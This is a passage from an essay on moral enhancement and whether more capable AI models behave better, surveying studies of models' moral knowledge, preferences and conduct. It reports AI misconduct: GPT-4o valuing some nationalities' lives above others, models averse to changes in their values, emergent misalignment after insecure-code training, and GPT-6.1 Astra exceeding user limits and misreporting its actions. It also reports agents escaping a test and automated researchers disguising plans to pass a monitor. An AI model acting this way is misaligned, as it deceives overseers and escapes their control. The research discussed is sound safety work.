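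The philosopher Owen Schaefer replied that this would rule out moral education too, since parents and teachers also have faults. He thought Andersson had confused being fallible with being bad. People might usually make good moral decisions but occasionally fail disastrously, and could then use their generally reliable judgement to plan a remedy. Andersson answered that racism, poverty and global warming don't look like occasional lapses, and that a racist usually acts on his moral judgements rather than against them.

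Persson and Savulescu can draw part of an answer from their writings. They admit in the book that nobody has found a drug with precise enough moral effects and that perhaps nobody will, so they are mainly asking for research. They also argued in 2016 that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. If so, people would begin with the reasoning they already have and use the treatment to strengthen it. This makes the plan less circular, but it fits badly with their earlier view that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory. If it were compulsory, officials would have to judge correctly what counts as an improvement for everyone, including people whose reasoning was better than the officials' own.

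One commenter on the post suggested a plan that doesn't depend on a wise government. Employers might prefer morally enhanced police officers, doctors and teachers, so people would take the treatment to get better jobs, and would then vote and raise children more responsibly. Another commenter replied that employers may mean "loyal" when they ask for "moral", and that governments may want citizens with the correct ideology. Anyone could pay people to take the right kind of treatment, but inhumane movements could also pay people to take the kind they prefer.

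Schaefer's own solution is for reformers to avoid deciding what the right values are. In his Oxford thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement* (2014), he calls an enhancement *direct* if it aims to give people the beliefs, motives or conduct that the enhancer considers right. An *indirect* enhancement makes people more reliable at finding and doing what is right, without assuming what that is. He recommends improving people's reasoning and reducing akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement), and he thinks ordinary education is one of the best methods.

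A small calculation shows what indirect enhancement requires. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a right option and a wrong one. Let *q* be the chance that she correctly judges which is right, and *f* the chance that she acts on her judgement. If she ignores a mistaken judgement, she does the right thing by luck. Her overall chance of acting rightly is

*qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

| Chance of judging correctly (*q*) | Weak self-control (*f* = 0.6) | Strong self-control (*f* = 0.9) |
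|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Self-control improves people's conduct if their judgement is right more than half the time and worsens it if their judgement is wrong more than half the time. It would therefore improve a fallible person's conduct but worsen a committed racist's, at least towards the people he despises. Schaefer and Andersson were arguing about something close to this, and Andersson objects that people with bad beliefs might become even worse if they were more motivated to act on them.

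Better reasoning should increase *q*, which would help both of them, but only if people reason badly because of errors rather than different starting values. Schaefer claims only that good reasoning tends to produce better moral views. The ethics professors behaved much like their colleagues, which suggests that better judgement may also have little effect without better self-control. Indirect enhancement is still the safer choice for reformers who doubt their own values, because the people they help can later disagree with them.

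### Whether small steps help

Schaefer told Andersson that even a cautious person should accept weak moral enhancements, which shift people's inclinations by a few percentage points, about as much as traditional methods do. It seems reasonable to hope that an agent could improve gradually this way, since each version would have to approve only a slight change. People often accept small changes in their values, for example by moving abroad or having children.

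Small steps can lead to worse values as well as better ones. In *The tale of Gandhi and the devil*, Gandhi considers giving up 20% of his goodness for money. He thinks of the good he could do with it, and he doubts that losing a fifth of his goodness would make him evil. Each deal might look reasonable, but five of them would leave him with 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%, of the goodness he started with. Each deal would also make the next one easier to accept, because he would be a worse man when he considered it.

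Suppose values lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and a person at *x* counts moving to *y* as a loss of (*x* − *y*)². Someone at 0 would count a jump to 10 as a loss of 100. If he moves one point at a time, he counts each step as a loss of only 1 when he takes it, so a payment of 2 per step would persuade him to go all the way to 10. The payments would total 20, whereas he would have demanded more than 100 to make the change all at once.

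This works only if he doesn't look ahead. A far-sighted agent at 0 would see where the first step was likely to lead and might refuse it, just as it would refuse the whole jump. Small steps can therefore lead a short-sighted agent to change goals it would otherwise preserve, but they can take it from kindness to cruelty as well as from cruelty to kindness. The bootstrapping problem remains, because the agent still needs a standard at each step for judging which direction is better.

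Gradual change gives an agent time to notice a mistake while it is still small enough to undo. But after five deals with the devil, Gandhi is a poor judge of what he has lost. A friend who has not changed would judge better, and a record of what Gandhi used to believe would also help. He could also ask the friend to reverse any change that the old Gandhi would have hated. That would protect Gandhi, but the same arrangement would keep the miser miserly, because his friend would cancel the treatment the first time he gave money away.

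## Whether more capable AI systems have behaved better

The examples of Gandhi and the miser are hypothetical, but several generations of AI models now exist, most more capable than the ones before. Researchers can test what these models know about morality, what they prefer and how they act. If moral quality rises with intelligence, more capable models should do better on all three.

Comparing AI systems is a seriously flawed way to test whether greater intelligence improves conduct, because developers also train the systems to behave well. In pretraining, the first of two main stages, a large language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and so picks up what people have written about right and wrong. In post-training, developers reward it for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A company that releases a more capable model has usually worked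 on its conduct as well, so better conduct could come from either change.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a more capable model behaves worse even though its developers tried to improve its conduct, greater ability was not enough to make it behave better.

### What models know about right and wrong

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were or weren't wrong, without telling them that GPT-4 had written half. According to The Psychologist, the raters tended to find GPT-4's explanations more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational than the human ones. But the human explanations came from university students, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference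 to style.

Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a stronger comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. They asked 900 people to rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are. The ratings show which advice readers found convincing, but readers may miss a consideration that an expert noticed.

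In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short cases to seven models and three human annotators per case, then compared the models' verdicts and reasons with the humans' separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

The Gemma model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matched the majority in 78.5% of cases and the one with 27 billion did so in 85.9%, while the GaMS models stayed at about 80% regardless of size. Almost all of Gemma's net gain came from cases about which of two options produced more welfare overall, where the smaller model had done no better than chance. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on questions of justice.

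The annotators and models chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and justice. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of principles both included by the number either included. In cases of everyday morality, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two leading models. People differed so much in their reasons that the models weren't far outside the human range. The models resembled each other much more closely than people did, perhaps because companies train them in similar ways.

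### Moral reasoning and general ability

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about moral dilemmas rather than which verdicts they reach. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force oneself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets, and the more important criteria count for more in the score. Neither scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with size and computing power, nor tests of mathematics, coding and science predicted how well models did. This suggests that moral reasoning does not simply come with general intelligence.

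Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this benchmark underrates the models. The philosophers had listed what a good analysis should cover, whereas the models had to write the analysis. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write a list too, and measured how much of the philosophers' list it contained. The results for five of the seven models they tried on 100 dilemmas were:

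| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list (%) | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The last two models are far smaller than the first three, but their lists are about as complete, so even quite weak models seem to have most of the moral knowledge this test requires. Their ordinary answers score about 15 points lower, so greater ability or better post-training probably helps a model use that knowledge. A list can also score well by including nearly everything, but giving advice requires deciding what matters most.

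Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After AI models rewrote them, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 90.2, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0. Either this kind of moral reasoning takes little general ability, or the revised test is too easy to distinguish good reasoning from adequate. The second probably explains at least part of the result, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could still fail where it has to notice for itself what matters.

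Other evidence suggests that this knowledge is fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a worldwide online study of whom a self-driving car should spare. In these tests, larger models agree closely with people's average preferences, but where people are divided, the models tend to favour one side almost every time.

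### Whether the reasons are more than rhetoric

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages. People think about punishment and self-interest at the lowest two, approval and rules at the middle two, and abstract principles at the highest two. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify, by stage, more than 600 answers that 13 other models gave to six moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife.

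The models' answers fell in the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for people. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, and the highest average was 6. Larger models scored higher, but size class explained only about 5% of the variation. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn to sound like mature moral thinkers because post-training rewards talk of dignity and universal rights.

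Kasat and colleagues' evidence shows that lofty moral language is a poor sign of capability, since small models produce it too. It is weaker evidence that the models' reasoning is empty. The researchers expected genuine moral reasoning to develop in models as it does in people, but a machine that learns from a vast range of human writing has no obvious reason to go through the same stages as a child.

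Some models also chose actions that Kasat and colleagues assigned to lower stages than the models' stated reasons. The mismatch was largest in several middle-sized models and smallest in the largest models with special training in reasoning. This would modestly support the moral claim if actions could be reliably assigned to stages. But a man might steal the drug because he values life above property or because he dreads living alone, so the theft alone doesn't show his stage.

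### What models prefer

Preferences are harder to test than knowledge, because a model's description of what it wants may be as rehearsed as its moral language. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for patterns in a very large number of choices. They gave 23 models pairs of possible events from a list of 500 and asked which event in each pair they preferred. The events included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

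The researchers presented each pair in both orders and described every event by an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the average is 1 for *x* and 0 for the alternative, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such values predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

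Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest showed circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option they valued most over 60% of the time. More capable models therefore look more like agents with definite goals, but those goals can still be bad, as Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula illustrates.

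Some of the preferences were troubling. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

The ten-to-one exchange rate could come from a slight national bias in a model that barely responds to the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N people from a country is *a* ln(N) + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number matters and *b* how much the country does. If two countries have the same *a* but their *b* values differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is e^(0.23/*a*), which is about 1.3 lives to one when *a* is 1 and ten to one when *a* is 0.1. A slight bias would still be a fault, but a less alarming one than a considered view that Americans are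 worth a tenth as much.

More capable models were generally more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though some were exceptions. Models' moderate preference for power gained without force did not change with scale. More capable models were also more averse to future changes in their own values, as the argument for goal preservation implies. These were only stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues did not find models resisting such changes. In other experiments, however, some models have acted to preserve their values during training.

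The models' preferences also became more alike as capability increased. Mazeika and colleagues think the large amount of training text the models share is a more likely cause than the one a moral realist might suggest, that intelligent minds discover the same moral truths. The preferences also rank human lives by nationality, which is unlikely to reflect a moral truth.

### How narrow training can spoil a model's character

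The best way to separate the effects of ability and training is to take one model and change only its training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, did this by training models to write code with security holes. The resulting models behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

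The models became malicious without being made less intelligent. A model trained on most of moral philosophy can apparently start behaving badly after brief training on unsafe code, which fits the orthogonality thesis and suggests that a model's good character may be rather shallow. The result also counts against a simple version of the thesis, in which every goal is independent of every other. Writing unsafe code and wishing to enslave people seem to be linked in the model, perhaps because both are typical of a character who means harm.

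Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards, so the training probably brings out tendencies that were already there. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task just as well and behaved better elsewhere.

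Bad character can also pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or the American emergency number 911. Training on the remaining numbers could still make a second model misaligned. This matters for any plan in which one generation of AI prepares the training data for the next, because someone could inspect every line of the data and find nothing wrong.

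### Whether models do what they judge right

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) notes that leading AI models have acknowledged in their reasoning that an act was unethical and then done it anyway. Ethics professors have shown a similar gap between judgment and behavior, as those who condemned eating meat often ate it at dinner.

The paper's experiment measures the gap between a model's moral judgement and its actions by presenting each situation twice. The model first judges, as an outside observer, which option is right, and then has to act in the same situation itself. For example, a model might say that an accountant should report a fraud, but leave the fraud out of its report when it is the accountant. According to the paper's subtitle, post-training decides whether models act on their own moral judgement. If that is right, greater capability alone won't close the gap, and models will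 have to be trained to do so.

This method compares the model only with itself, so researchers don't have to decide whose morality is correct. But a model that rates fraud as acceptable and commits it gets a perfect score.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Most comparisons of models' conduct use artificial situations, but OpenAI faced a practical decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping short of the full task, but worse at staying within the limits that users had set. It might carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

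OpenAI also found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, and in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The press reports do not name the evaluations or give any rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the difference was.

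Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted limits and letting it push through obstacles. A more persistent agent could overstep those limits in more tasks even if it were more careful at each step. Suppose one agent gives up after 10 steps and has a 1% chance of overstepping at each. It oversteps in about 10% of its tasks. A second agent takes 100 steps with only a 0.5% chance at each, and oversteps in about 39% of its tasks. The second agent behaves better only if we count by the step, and the people whose systems it enters will probably count by the task.

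This case refutes the strong claim that a more capable successor always behaves better. OpenAI wanted an obedient and honest model and had strong commercial reasons to produce one. The case is only weak evidence for the opposite claim, that capability makes models worse, because training against laziness may have caused the problem, and OpenAI said it would investigate. The company also had other problems that year with models it had already built, including agents that escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

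### A model that corrects its own answers

A model's moral knowledge can still be useful when its conduct falls short, because developers can use the knowledge to correct the conduct. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for this in 2022, called Constitutional AI. Its first phase works like this:

1. The researchers give the model a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, and the model answers.
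2. They give it a principle from a written list, the "constitution", and ask it to explain how its answer falls short.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the fault. They can repeat the criticism and rewriting with other principles.
4. They train the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to give such answers straight away.

In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices supply the reward for further training, so people don't have to judge thousands of harmful answers.

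Suppose someone asks a model how to read his wife's private messages, and it explains how to break into her phone. When the researchers ask whether the answer respects other people's privacy, the model correctly judges that it doesn't and rewrites it as a refusal that suggests talking to her. It already had the knowledge to give the second answer the first time. This loop of critique and revision can therefore improve a mind whose judgement is better than its conduct, much as self-control improves a person whose judgement is usually right.

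This is only a partial answer to the moral bootstrapping problem, because humans chose the principles, including privacy, and decided that the model should follow them. Hibbard's worry that companies would define the standard to suit themselves therefore still applies. The model also can't correct a fault it doesn't detect, however often it reviews its answer.

### AI researchers that improve other models

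Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a larger part of the work by having them invent ways to train better behaviour instead of following a fixed loop. Humans chose ten kinds of failure to address, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

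For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared. An agent would then propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the agent's code. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score from a separate program and shared the result with the others. The agents were not allowed to train on test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

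The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model's answers were truthful in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

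For each of the ten failures, the leading method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. They usually also helped in longer simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke misconduct.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

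The experiment closest to recursive self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a model can help improve the conduct of a more capable one. But the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and the 65% is probably inflated because Sonnet 5 chose its data by results on the same kind of audit.

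Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none became a method they reported. They note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence of what a more determined cheat could do.

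Chen and colleagues don't know whether the improvements in their experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods harmed abilities they did not measure. The agents need a test to improve against, so they can't address a failure that nobody has noticed. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues worry that conduct could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

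*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility that could arise even if the AI researchers are honest. Much of the research needed to make a more capable model safe has no clear test of success, so people and AI systems have to judge whether an argument is convincing, and both may overlook the same mistake. The people in charge would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't, and they might use it to work on the safety of its successor.
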